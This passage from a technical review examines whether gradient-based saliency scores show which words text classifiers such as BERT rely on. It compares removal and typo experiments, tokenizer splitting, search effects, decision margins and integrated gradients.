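The norm's score of 40.4% is evidence against an extreme version of the third view, in which gradient scores find only the words where unfamiliar input disrupts the model. RoBERTa had trained on masks, and its high-gradient words still mattered more than random ones. But training on masks also changes a model. The norm scored only 26.1% with retraining, and Madsen and colleagues suspect that the absence of leakage and better-behaved gradients both contributed to the higher score. They couldn't run the same test on an ordinary RoBERTa, because masks would have been unfamiliar to it. Their result therefore doesn't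 show how much of the accuracy drop in the original typo experiment came from unfamiliar input.

### Two kinds of removal in larger models

Retraining is impractical for most large language models. Basu and Chakraborty instead leave the model unchanged and compare two ways of removing all but the top 20% of tokens: deletion and replacement with words from other examples.

Deleting tokens and replacing them can lead to opposite conclusions. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens with the most attention beat 86.4% of random sets under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement. Across 28 pairs of model and task, switching methods moved attention's score across the researchers' 55% threshold five times. In other cases the choice made almost no difference. For the same Llama model and task, the gradient's score was 83.7% under deletion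 and 83.4% under replacement.

Deletion often gave higher figures than replacement on short texts, while replacement gave higher figures for most models on long reviews. Basu and Chakraborty think this is because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves a badly broken text. Replacement can produce unnatural English too, as in their example, where a phrase about a "gorgeous" and "seductive" film becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The borrowed words can also bring in evidence for another label.

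Masking gave even worse results for a model that was never trained on masks. In a test of GPT-2 on 100 short film reviews, the top gradient tokens beat 52.8% of random sets when the other words were deleted, but only 22.0% when the other words were replaced with a token for unknown words.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared their method with ERASER, an older benchmark that reports the raw effect of removing important text. They applied both to the written reasoning of ten large models on six tasks, removing whole sentences. When they measured how much the removal hurt the answer, the two methods disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only ERASER gave a positive result. In one case, the raw score was 0.95 because removing almost anything did serious damage, but the chosen sentences beat only 19% of random sets. Sun and colleagues' experiment is safer from this mistake because they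 reported random typos alongside the others.

These tests also measure something different from the typo experiment. Basu and Chakraborty's main test measures whether the top words are enough to preserve a prediction, while Sun and colleagues measured whether damaging those words changes the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both among several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness. In a review with five strong positive words, any one may be enough for the prediction without being necessary for it.

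### Controlling how much text remains

A comparison of methods can also go wrong when one removes more text than another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, which is between 0 and 1. The test sets the embeddings of the dropped words to zero and measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more words, so the model's output stays closer to the original.

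On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while plain gradients kept about 21. The random scores got 0.132 for preserving the output and the gradients got 0.087, so meaningless scores appeared more faithful.

Huang and Chan solve this by raising every score to the same power, chosen so that the average equals a target. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 average 0.47. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.33. The words' ranking by score stays the same, but on average the program now keeps one word in three. They repeated the test for targets from 5% to 95% and averaged the results.

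With this control, plain gradients beat random scores at preserving the output on all five datasets, for both Llama and Mistral. They were less reliable at finding words whose removal changes it. On the short film reviews, removing words according to the gradients changed the output less than removing them at random (0.290 against 0.312 for one model, and 0.374 against 0.466 for the other). This is the closest of Huang and Chan's tests to the max-grad condition, and it goes against the 2020 result. But the models and the kind of damage were different, and the test depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Most methods beat random scores only at the higher targets, particularly on the short reviews. Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed embeddings are also unnatural inputs, so their control removes one source of error but not the out-of-distribution problem.

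The fairest comparison in the typo experiment is the one that allows a single typo, because when more were allowed, the stopping rule left the three conditions with different numbers of typos.

When a model writes several words, researchers must also decide which text to damage. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, scored the tokens behind each new word in a model's answers to 120 questions. The words the model had already written received 29% of the total, and the question received 25%. To measure how the question shaped the answer, a test should therefore damage only the question, hold the written words fixed, and measure the change in the probability of the original answer. This complication doesn't arise with a film-review classifier, which gives only one label.

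### What would settle the dispute

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs set two conditions for calling a score faithful. *Agreement* means that the score predicts the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated error. *Validity*, for masking, means that the model was trained on masked text. They argue that gradient scores fail on agreement and that ordinary removal tests fail on validity. The typo experiment gives some evidence of agreement, since larger gradients went with more damage, but BERT had no special training on misspelt reviews.

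A new version of the experiment could come closer to meeting both conditions. Researchers could train a second BERT on reviews with typos and masks in random words, so that neither would be unfamiliar or reveal the label. They could then test both models on reviews in which the highest-gradient, lowest-gradient or random words were damaged, once with typos and once with masks. If the gap in accuracy between masking high-gradient words and masking random words largely disappeared in the second model, confusion would more likely explain the original result, whereas a remaining gap would favor reliance. The test would need masks as well as typos because the second model might learn to read "inspird" as "inspire", in which case the typo would remove no information.

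The second model might rely on different words from the first, so the original BERT has to be tested separately. Researchers could replace each high-gradient word with a correctly spelt neutral word and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop caused by a typo in the same place. A neutral word removes the original word's sentiment without adding odd fragments. If typos lowered accuracy much more than neutral words did, the fragments would be responsible for the difference.

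Researchers could measure fragility most directly in a model trained with a planted rule, because they would know which tokens determine the label. They could leave those tokens alone and put typos in the ordinary words with the largest gradients. Any change in prediction would then be due to fragility, because the misspelled words have no bearing on the correct label.

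## Why one or two edits can flip a prediction

A single max-grad typo per review lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%. The simplest explanation is that a short review expresses its opinion in a few words and the typo hides one of them. But a prediction can also flip for other reasons, even if the model barely relied on the word. The typo breaks the word into unfamiliar pieces, the program may have tried many typos before keeping one, and some of the reviews were probably near the decision boundary already.

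### Opinions that rest on a few words

Deleting a word removes its evidence without leaving odd fragments behind. In *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020) deleted either the words that LIME ranked highest or words chosen at random. They never deleted very common words such as "the", so even the random deletions removed words with some content.

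One of their classifiers was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sentence forwards and backwards. On short film reviews, deleting the top LIME word lowered its accuracy from 89.5% to 77.0%, while deleting a random word lowered it to 84.7%. Deleting three words lowered it to 70.1% with LIME's ranking and 81.9% with random selection. One deletion made much less difference on long IMDB reviews, where accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.1% without the top LIME word and to 89.5% without a random word. This is consistent with short reviews having only a few informative words and long ones having many.

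The pattern was much weaker for FastText, a simpler classifier. Deleting LIME's top word from each short review lowered FastText's accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%, and deleting a random word lowered it to 85.3%. Either FastText relies on more words, or LIME is worse at finding the words FastText relies on.

Misspellings show a similar effect of length. Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted one-letter edit on short reviews, and BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. Jezabek and Singh (2022), in *MockingBERT*, ran the same search on IMDB reviews, where accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 66.8%, although a longer text offers more edits to try. (Their BERT read just the first 128 tokens, so the difference in length was smaller than it sounds.)

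Jezabek and Singh also tried a search that didn't need gradients. They ranked words by how much more often they appear in reviews of one class than the other, then tried up to four typos in each of up to 40 words, one typo at a time. This lowered accuracy from 88% to 72.6%, using an average of 133 runs of the model per review instead of 1,574. So misspelling words that carry sentiment across the dataset finds many of the edits that flip predictions. This isn't strong evidence that BERT relies on those words, because 40 words may cover most of the content words in 128 tokens and there was no comparison with random words.

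### Words in pieces

Sun and colleagues blamed the way BERT splits misspelt words such as "inspird". Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) independently made the same argument in *Noisy Text Data*. In their example, BERT splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e". They argue that no combination of the embeddings of these three pieces comes close to the embedding of "nature".

Newer tokenizers can have the same weakness. *TokSuite* (2025) compared language models that used different tokenizers and found that typos tended to do more harm to models with whole words as tokens, because one wrong character can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that already use smaller pieces split the misspelt word more consistently. Correctly spelt words can also be split. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which becomes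 "O", "str", "ich" and "es", and describes a few cases where a synonym that avoided the split gave better results.

The harm from a typo could come from losing the word's meaning or from the fragments the tokenizer splits the misspelt word into. Kumar and colleagues' data suggest that the loss is enough. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, they replaced BERT's tokenizer with one that turned every misspelt word into a token for unknown words. When they changed 10% of the characters, the score fell by 0.28 (from 0.69 to 0.41), compared with 0.24 (from 0.89 to 0.65) with the usual tokenizer. The fragments did no more damage than the unknown-word token, though the comparison is rough because BERT hadn't learned to work with the replacement tokenizer and started from a much lower score.

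Pruthi and colleagues found contrary evidence when they tried to defend BERT against misspellings. They put a second network in front of it to predict the intended spelling of each word. This network receives a word's first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between, so it can't detect a swap of two inner letters. When it didn't recognise a word, it passed the misspelling on, consulted a more general word recogniser, or replaced the word with "a". They compared this defence with a spell checker and with further training on misspelt reviews.

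| Defence | No attack | Worst one-letter edit | Worst two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Training on misspellings that fooled BERT | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recognition, passing unknown words on | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Word recognition, general recogniser as backup | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
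| Word recognition, "a" for unknown words | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

After the worst edit, BERT's accuracy was 75.0% when unknown words were replaced with "a", compared with 68.0% when the misspelt words were passed on. Replacing a word with "a" destroys whatever evidence it held, so lost evidence can't be the whole problem with a bad misspelling. Replacement even worked slightly better than consulting the general recogniser, which got more words right.

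The fragments themselves may have been misleading, or the attacker may have had more of them to choose from. Dozens of misspellings of a word can reach BERT as dozens of different inputs, but if the recogniser turns them all into "a", the attacker has only one option. Pruthi and colleagues call the share of distinct inputs that an attacker can produce *sensitivity*, and found that it usually mattered more than how many words the recogniser got wrong.

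The effect of splitting is easier to isolate when the letters stay the same. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, fed models the same text in unusual pieces, such as "probable" split into "prob" and "able". They measured how far this shifted the internal numbers of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, at successive stages of training. The average shift shrank during training in every layer they tracked except the last, where it grew. The model still interpreted most of the tasks correctly, and with an unusual split it sometimes solved programming problems that it had failed with the normal one.

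An unusual split therefore doesn't erase a word's meaning for a model like this, which had learned to put many words back together. This may not hold for the 2018 BERT, which is far smaller and was trained on much less text. With a typo, a model must also handle a missing or wrong letter.

### The worst of many typos

Suppose each possible typo in a review has a 3% chance of flipping the prediction. One typo chosen at random will then succeed 3% of the time, but a program that tries 20 will succeed about 46% of the time, since $1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$. (Real typos in the same word aren't independent, so the true gain would be smaller.)

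Searching for the most harmful typo may also make the gradient norm look like a better guide to reliance than it is. If typos move a word's embedding in random directions, the estimated changes in loss average about zero, and nearly half of all typos would help the classifier. But the spread around zero grows with the gradient norm. If the changes follow a bell curve and the search tries 20 typos, the worst one is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. The search therefore finds more harmful typos for words with large gradient norms, even if no typo removes any of a word's meaning.

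The results by type of edit fit this account. For each type, the table shows how many edits Pruthi and colleagues' rules would allow in the word "beautiful", and BERT's accuracy after the worst edit of that type anywhere in the review. The counts assume up to six neighbouring keys per letter and 26 letters to insert.

| Type of edit | Options in "beautiful" | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two inner letters | 6 | 64.1 |
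| Delete an inner letter | 7 | 59.2 |
| Hit a neighbouring key | about 40 | 54.3 |
| Insert a letter | about 200 | 46.2 |

The worst edit did more damage when there were more edits to choose from. Pruthi and colleagues explain the order the same way. Insertions did the least harm in the 2020 experiment, perhaps because Sun and colleagues' program tried only a few likely insertions per word, while the exhaustive search could insert any letter at any inner position.

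Accuracy fell to 45.8% in Pruthi and colleagues' exhaustive search, but only to 69.0% with Sun and colleagues' single max-grad typo. This suggests that the gradient often picks the wrong word, but the exhaustive search also relied mostly on insertions. When limited to neighbouring keys, which are closer to Sun and colleagues' typos, the search flipped about 40% of the reviews BERT had classified correctly, instead of 49%.

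Some of the gap comes from the list of typos rather than the choice of word. Gradient saliency may have led to the right word in reviews where Sun and colleagues' list had no typo that would flip the prediction. The classifiers were also trained differently, since only Sun and colleagues used labelled phrases as well as whole sentences. But the exhaustive search was run under tighter restrictions, which could have made the gap smaller than it would otherwise be.

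A fairer test of the gradient would keep the search the same and vary only the order of the words. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) did this with synonyms and related words instead of typos. The program went through the words of a review in a given order, replaced each with the most damaging option on a list, and stopped when BERT's prediction flipped. One version ordered the words by gradient norm, averaged over each word's tokens, and another ordered them randomly. Greedy search, a slower version, tried every word at each step and made the single most damaging replacement. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded.

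| Reviews and list of replacements | Random order | Gradient order | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, similar embeddings | 17.6 | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| Film, HowNet dictionary | 48.8 | 56.6 | 78.6 |
| Film, WordNet dictionary | 53.4 | 53.4 | 59.4 |
| Yelp, similar embeddings | 29.9 | 33.2 | 39.5 |
| Yelp, HowNet dictionary | 72.3 | 77.6 | 93.2 |
| Yelp, WordNet dictionary | 53.9 | 53.7 | 63.2 |

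Gradient order beat random order by at most 7.8 points and twice made no real difference. This understates the gradient's value for a single edit, because the program could eventually change every word, so a good order mostly helps it succeed sooner. The gain in speed was also modest. Gradient order needed 10% to 32% fewer runs of the model than random order on Yelp, and about the same number on film reviews. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, gives one reason, which is that the length of the gradient without its direction can't predict precisely what a particular replacement will do.

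An attack can misspell fewer words and lower accuracy just as much if it tries more typos on each word. When Jezabek and Singh's program kept its typos and added more, misspelling 20 IMDB words with one try each lowered BERT's accuracy to about 60%. Misspelling ten words with up to four tries each also lowered it to about 60%.

Misspellings made without any search do less harm. Kumar and colleagues replaced random letters with ones from neighbouring keys. Changing 5% of the characters, which would affect about four words in an average short review, lowered BERT's F1 on those reviews from 0.89 to 0.80. In the 2020 experiment, four random typos lowered accuracy by almost 26 points. Much of the difference is probably because Kumar and colleagues ran each review once and didn't stop at the first failure. They also added noise to the training data, so their BERT had been trained on some misspelt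 words. Even so, they call the drop from random misspellings substantial. With 10% of characters changed, F1 fell to 0.70 on the short reviews and from 0.93 to 0.62 on IMDB. Long reviews lost their advantage once the number of typos grew with their length.

Recent attacks on search engines also combine gradients with trial and error. Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, inserted one word from a user's query into a document to raise its rank. They tried the word in each of the 20 positions with the largest gradient norms and kept the best result. With a BERT ranker, this raised the document's rank 91% of the time, compared with 57% when they put the word at the start. With a different ranker, the success rate rose only from 57% to 65%. They didn't test 20 random positions, so most of the improvement may come from trying many positions rather than from using the gradient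 to choose them.

### Close calls

A prediction flips when an edit moves the model's output past the decision boundary, where the model gives the two classes equal probability. If the logit for "positive" is 2 higher than the logit for "negative", an edit must reduce that difference by more than 2 to flip the prediction. If the difference is only 0.1, almost any edit might flip it.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes the condition precise. Let $m$ be the input's margin, the distance its score must move to reach the boundary. Let $s$ be the largest movement that the linear approximation predicts for changes of a given size, and $r$ a limit on the approximation's error. Then

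$$s > m + r$$

guarantees that some change of that size flips the prediction, and $s < m - r$ rules it out. Between the two, the approximation can't settle the matter. The result assumes that the text's numbers can move in any direction, whereas real typos offer only certain jumps, so a fatal change may exist that no typo produces.

Small margins alone can't explain why max-grad typos did more damage than min-grad ones, because both were tested on the same reviews, with the same starting margins. A review so close to the boundary that any typo would flip it should also flip in the min-grad test, but only about 10 of BERT's 810 correctly classified reviews flipped after one min-grad typo. Margins matter in combination with the other causes because they determine how large a shift is needed to flip a prediction. A typo that reduces the logit gap by 1 flips a review with a gap of 0.8 but not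 one with a gap of 3, even though BERT may rely on the misspelt word equally in both.

A model's confidence can be a misleading guide to its margin, because a confident prediction can still be close to the decision boundary if the model's output changes steeply nearby. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) called an image attackable if a very small change could make a classifier mislabel it. A network they trained to spot such images did better than measures of the classifier's uncertainty, so they concluded that uncertainty is a poor stand-in for distance to the boundary. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies the same definition to text, using the smallest edit that flips the label.

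In document ranking, Karmakar and colleagues found that inserting one word most easily moved documents ranked between about 40 and 80 out of 100. They suggest that documents near the top already have scores close to the maximum, and that those near the bottom are too far from the query's topic for one word to help.

### Random typos in large language models

Random typos still lower the accuracy of current models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelt random words in four tasks: answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, applying physical common sense, choosing the next sentence, and solving school mathematics problems. In each word, they either replaced a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent characters. For comparison, they added fillers such as "um" without misspelling anything.

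With one word in ten misspelt, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard slips and 56.9% with swaps. Fillers left it at 84.0%. Averaged over the four sets, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with keyboard slips and 85.8% with swaps. Letting it reason at length didn't help. Its accuracy then fell from 90.5% to 75.8% with keyboard slips and 81.8% with swaps. The GPT-5.4 tests used only 100 questions per set, so the apparent harm from extra reasoning could partly be noise.

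Zhu and colleagues argue that the main cause is the splitting of words into unfamiliar tokens. Over 4,160 examples that the smaller models had first answered correctly, more splitting went with more errors. But those examples combined typo rates from 5% to 30%, and more typos mean both more splitting and more lost information. A direct comparison was less clear. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with keyboard slips and 66.2% when ordinary words added the same number of tokens, a gap of only 2 points on 500 problems. With swaps, which split words just as much as slips, it scored 68.2%, better than with the added ordinary words. In the main results, the same model at the same typo rate had dropped to 51.8% with slips and 42.0% with swaps, so it's hard to know how reliable the comparison is.

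Their tests of other errors show that splitting words isn't enough on its own to cause a large drop in accuracy. They gave a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, 100 mathematics problems containing mistakes typical of scanned text, such as a zero for the letter O. These mistakes split more words than swaps did, but lowered accuracy only from 95% to 91%, while swaps lowered it to 79%. Homophones, which split no words, lowered it to 93%. Zhu and colleagues think the model has often seen the pieces that scanning errors produce.

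Which part of the text a typo hits seems to matter more. In mathematics problems with swapped characters, the answer became wrong 77% of the time if a swap had hit a number and 33% otherwise. Part of this difference doesn't reflect fragility, because a swap can turn 48 into 84, and the model may then correctly solve a different problem. In a better test, Zhu and colleagues used problems with an irrelevant sentence added and swapped characters either in the content needed for the answer or in an equally long irrelevant part. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the swaps were in the needed content and by 2.5 when they were in the irrelevant part. This is good evidence that the damage depends on whether the model needs the text, although altered numbers may account for some of the 21 points.

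To find out what goes wrong inside the models, they also restored the clean text's embeddings, its attention pattern, or both while a model read the misspelt problem. Clean embeddings alone recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy in only one model of four (56% in Llama). Clean attention alone made three models worse. Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% in three models. So the harm comes from both the misspelt tokens and how the model distributes its attention over them, at least in these tests of 100 problems per model.

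Repairing the text worked less well than it had on Pruthi and colleagues' film reviews. In mathematics, a spell checker recovered 13% of the accuracy lost to keyboard slips, but it lowered accuracy further after swaps because it chose the wrong words. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote yes-or-no questions to fix their spelling, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it also changed passages that the answers depended on.

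### The same position with a different replacement

Zhu and colleagues chose both the words and the typos at random. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose positions at random and, at each one, compared a carefully selected replacement with a random one. They tested four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models on passages from Wikipedia.

At each position, the program used the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the loss. It then ran the model with each of the 50 tokens with the highest estimates and kept the one that raised the loss most, if any did. For each replacement, it also made a copy of the text with a random token in the same position. Any difference in the model's results on the two copies must come from the choice of token, since the positions are identical.

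For the smallest GPT-2, the loss on clean text was 3.92. Replacing up to 5% of the tokens raised it to 5.38 with selected tokens and to 4.81 with random tokens in the same places. At 30%, the losses were 11.03 and 8.52. Selected tokens raised the loss more in all six models at both rates. But random tokens produced over 60% of the same increase for this GPT-2, so most of the increase didn't depend on choosing the replacement well.

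Testing the candidates contributed more than the gradient did. When the shortlist held only the gradient's top choice, the loss at 30% was 8.91, not much above the 8.52 for random tokens. With a shortlist of 100, it was 11.65. The comparison isn't exact, because a program with one candidate keeps the original token whenever that candidate doesn't raise the loss, so it may make fewer changes. Still, the linear estimate seems much better at producing a list of promising replacements than at picking the best one.

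The loss also seems to include the model's prediction error on the replacement tokens themselves, so the search may partly have found tokens that are just very unlikely. Chan and colleagues' other measure avoids this by comparing the text the model writes next, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. By this measure, selected tokens still had more effect than random ones on the same GPT-2, but their advantage was smaller. The difference from the original continuation was 0.25 with selected tokens and 0.18 with random ones at the 5% rate, and 0.64 and 0.57 at 30%.

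The results from Yoo and colleagues and from Chan and colleagues suggest that much of the success of gradient-guided attacks comes from trial and error. Neither experiment shows how much trial and error contributed to the 69.0%, because Yoo and colleagues allowed many edits and Chan and colleagues never used the gradient to choose a position.

### How to separate the causes

An experiment on the original BERT could separate the four causes by trying several changes at the same place in each review. Researchers would pick the word with the largest gradient norm and, for comparison, a random word with the same number of letters. The lengths should match because an exhaustive search tries more typos on a longer word and so has more chances to flip the prediction. "It" has about a dozen possible slips to a neighbouring key, and "inspire" has about 40.

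They would then change each word in five ways:

| Change | Removes the word's evidence | Adds unfamiliar pieces | Uses search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same letters, unusual split | no | yes | no |
| One random neutral word | yes | no | no |
| Worst of 20 neutral words | yes | no | yes |
| One random typo | partly | yes | no |
| Worst of 20 typos | partly | yes | yes |

For the unusual split, "inspire" might become "ins", "pi" and "re", if BERT's vocabulary has those pieces. A large effect would mean that BERT can't recognize the word from these pieces, even though every letter is present. If a random neutral word did nearly as much damage as the worst of 20 typos, lost evidence would explain most of the original result. If only the two searches did much damage, the result would be due more to trying many edits than to BERT's reliance on the word.

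The researchers should record the gap between the two logits before and after each edit, as well as whether the label flipped, because a tiny shift can flip the label when the logits are close. An edit that shrinks the gap from 4 to 1 has a much larger effect than one that moves it from 0.1 to −0.1, even though only the second flips the label.

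## Why the damage levels off once the top-ranked words are corrupted

The first four max-grad typos lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.9% to 54.1%, but the next six lowered it by only about one more point, while random typos kept reducing accuracy. The plateau may mean that the gradients no longer identified words that mattered, even though such words remained. It could also be due to the procedure, if later typos fell on words that were already misspelled.

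Random typos flipped between 6% and 10% of the reviews that BERT still labelled correctly at the start of each of the ten rounds. Max-grad typos flipped 26% of such reviews in the first round, 10%, 8% and 6% in the next three, and less than 1% in each round after that. They flipped none in the last three rounds, when accuracy stayed at 53.0%. That is 462 correct reviews out of 872, and one more error would have lowered the figure to 52.9%.

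The damage may level off for any of three reasons. The program may have kept choosing words it had already misspelt. The reviews that were still classified correctly may have contained several clues to the same opinion. Or some important words may have had gradients close to zero, so the program never chose them.

### Returning to the same word

Repeated selection is the explanation that Sun and colleagues give for the flat curve after the seventh round.

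The algorithm, as printed, can select the same word repeatedly, because it picks the word with the largest gradient whether or not that word already has a typo. It would then list typos for the misspelling. It could even restore the original word, because "e" and "d" are neighbours on the keyboard and the slip that turned "inspire" into "inspird" can also turn it back. While the algorithm keeps selecting the same word, the other words stay intact. Repeated selection would therefore flatten the curve even when a typo in another word would flip the prediction.

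Max-grad typos flipped no reviews in the last three rounds, which supports this explanation. In the same rounds, even min-grad typos flipped 8 of about 740 surviving reviews. At that rate, max-grad typos would have flipped about five of their 462 survivors if they had still been landing in new words, even badly chosen ones. The comparison is rough, since reviews that survive max-grad typos may be harder to flip than those that survive min-grad ones.

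The test with human readers also hints that the program sometimes returned to words it had already corrupted. Raising the limit from one typo to five more than doubled the number of random-set sentences in which readers noticed an error, but the number rose only slightly in the max-grad set. At the five-typo limit, more than half of the max-grad sentences should have gone through all five rounds. If each round had corrupted a new word, readers would probably have noticed errors in more of them. This evidence is indirect, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often the program returned to a word.

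### Do altered words keep large gradients?

Repeated selection requires a misspelt word to keep the largest gradient in the sentence. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, tested something close to this while building a detector for text that an attacker has altered. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the model's predicted class, and score each word by adding the gradient norms of its tokens.
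2. Take the 20 words with the highest scores.
3. Mask each of these words in turn and measure how far the average of the model's final token vectors moves.
4. Give the scores and movements to a small recurrent network, which decides whether someone has altered the text.

The experiments tested attacks on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, using IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews and news items. Of the three attack programs, TextFooler and BERT-Attack replaced whole words, and DeepWordBug changed characters.

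Tuck and Verma found that on Yelp reviews with RoBERTa, the top 20 words included more than 80% of the altered ones for all three attacks when the attacker changed between one and six words. A ranking based on attention did much worse on heavily altered reviews, where it identified less than 40% of the changed words.

Altered words tend to have large gradients, but this doesn't show that they have the largest. A place in the top 20 is informative in a long Yelp review, but in a 19-word film review the top 20 would include every word. Adding up the norms also favours misspelt words, because "inspird" is split into three pieces and gets the sum of three norms, while "inspire" might get only one. Sun and colleagues used the largest norm in each word, which gives split words less of an advantage.

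Tuck and Verma also kept only successful attacks, those that changed the model's prediction. By contrast, BERT still labelled the reviews on the plateau correctly after every typo. A misspelling that has just flipped a prediction may well have a larger gradient than one that has not.

For character edits, finding the altered words did not help the detector much. Across 24 combinations of dataset, model and ranking method, the rank correlation between the quality of the ranking and the detector's accuracy was −0.10 for DeepWordBug, compared with 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler. On IMDB reviews altered by DeepWordBug, the detector for RoBERTa was right 95.8% of the time using gradients and 93.6% using random words. The gradients did locate most of the misspellings, but these results suggest that the detector was responding to something else.

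A typo may make the model more sensitive at many positions in the text, not just at the misspelt word. Masking a word moved the model's average vector about 1.9 times as far in altered texts as in originals, and the ratio was almost the same whether the words were chosen by gradient or at random. Tuck and Verma's results make repeated selection plausible, but they don't show that it happened in short film reviews.

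### Two clues to the same opinion

Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it". Suppose that "great" and "liked" each add 3 to the gap between the logits for "positive" and "negative", and the rest of the text subtracts 1. With both words present, the gap is 5 and the probability of "positive" is 0.99. With one of them missing, the gap is 2 and the probability is still 0.88. The prediction flips only when both are missing, which lowers the gap to −1 and the probability to 0.27.

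When a text contains two clues to its label, ranking the words only once, on the undamaged text, can miss the second clue. In Madsen and colleagues' example, masking words in the order of such a ranking removes "great" first and "movie" second, but leaves "I really liked it" untouched.

Gradients can produce exactly this mistake. Suppose the model uses only the stronger of the two clues, so that its output is

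$$f = \max(g, l)$$

where $g = 3$ is the strength of "great" and $l = 2.5$ is the strength of "liked". Strengthening "great" slightly would raise the output, so its slope is 1. Strengthening "liked" slightly would do nothing, so its slope is 0. If a typo reduces $g$ to 0, the output falls only to 2.5, and the slopes change places.

However, Sun and colleagues' program ranked the words again after every typo, so in this example it would have moved on to "liked" in the second round. Redundancy alone would therefore delay the damage but not stop it. It can contribute to a plateau only if something else keeps the program away from the second clue. Repeated selection of the same word would do that, because the program would keep returning to the misspelt "great" while "liked" kept the prediction positive.

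Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give an even more redundant example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective may change nothing. They also tested how scores behave when several words carry the same evidence. They gave film reviews random labels, then added either a word or a whole sentence that revealed the label, such as "terrible" or "Not worth the money!" They trained a model on these texts and checked how many of the added words each method ranked at the top.

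With a single added word in every review, the gradient norm's precision was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for integrated gradients and 1.00 for leave-one-out. With an added sentence, precision fell to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.72, respectively. Some of the low scores behind this drop may be correct, because a model can recognise "Not worth the money!" from "worth" and "money" alone. Zhou and Shah still count low scores for the other words as misses.

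### When the slope is zero

A word can also matter a great deal and have no gradient at all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a function of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so both the gradient norm and gradient-times-input are 0. Yet the input accounts for the whole output, since setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

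Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies it by the distance travelled. For input number $i$, the score is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline in which every embedding is zero.

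The flat half of the line contributes nothing here, but in a real network its slopes may be small rather than zero. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how much these small slopes affect the total. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved theorems meant to single out integrated gradients as the natural choice, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims.

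Zhang and Wang's second-order correction would not help in this example, because the curvature at $x = 2$ is also zero. It works when the function curves at the input. In tests on parts of three language models, their warning ratio flagged 7% to 19% of the components, and correcting only those reduced the median error by 10% to 30%.

BERT's high confidence in the correct label cannot explain the plateau. When BERT is very confident, the loss barely changes with any word, but in a two-class model this shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Flatness can change the ranking only if it affects some words more than others, so it must arise inside the network.

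Gradients can underestimate importance in attention, where softmax turns each token's score into a weight. The slope of a weight $s$ with respect to its own score is $s(1 - s)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. *AtP* (2024) reports that gradients underestimate the importance of many parts of language models for this reason, and proposes recomputing the attention weights instead of relying on their slopes.

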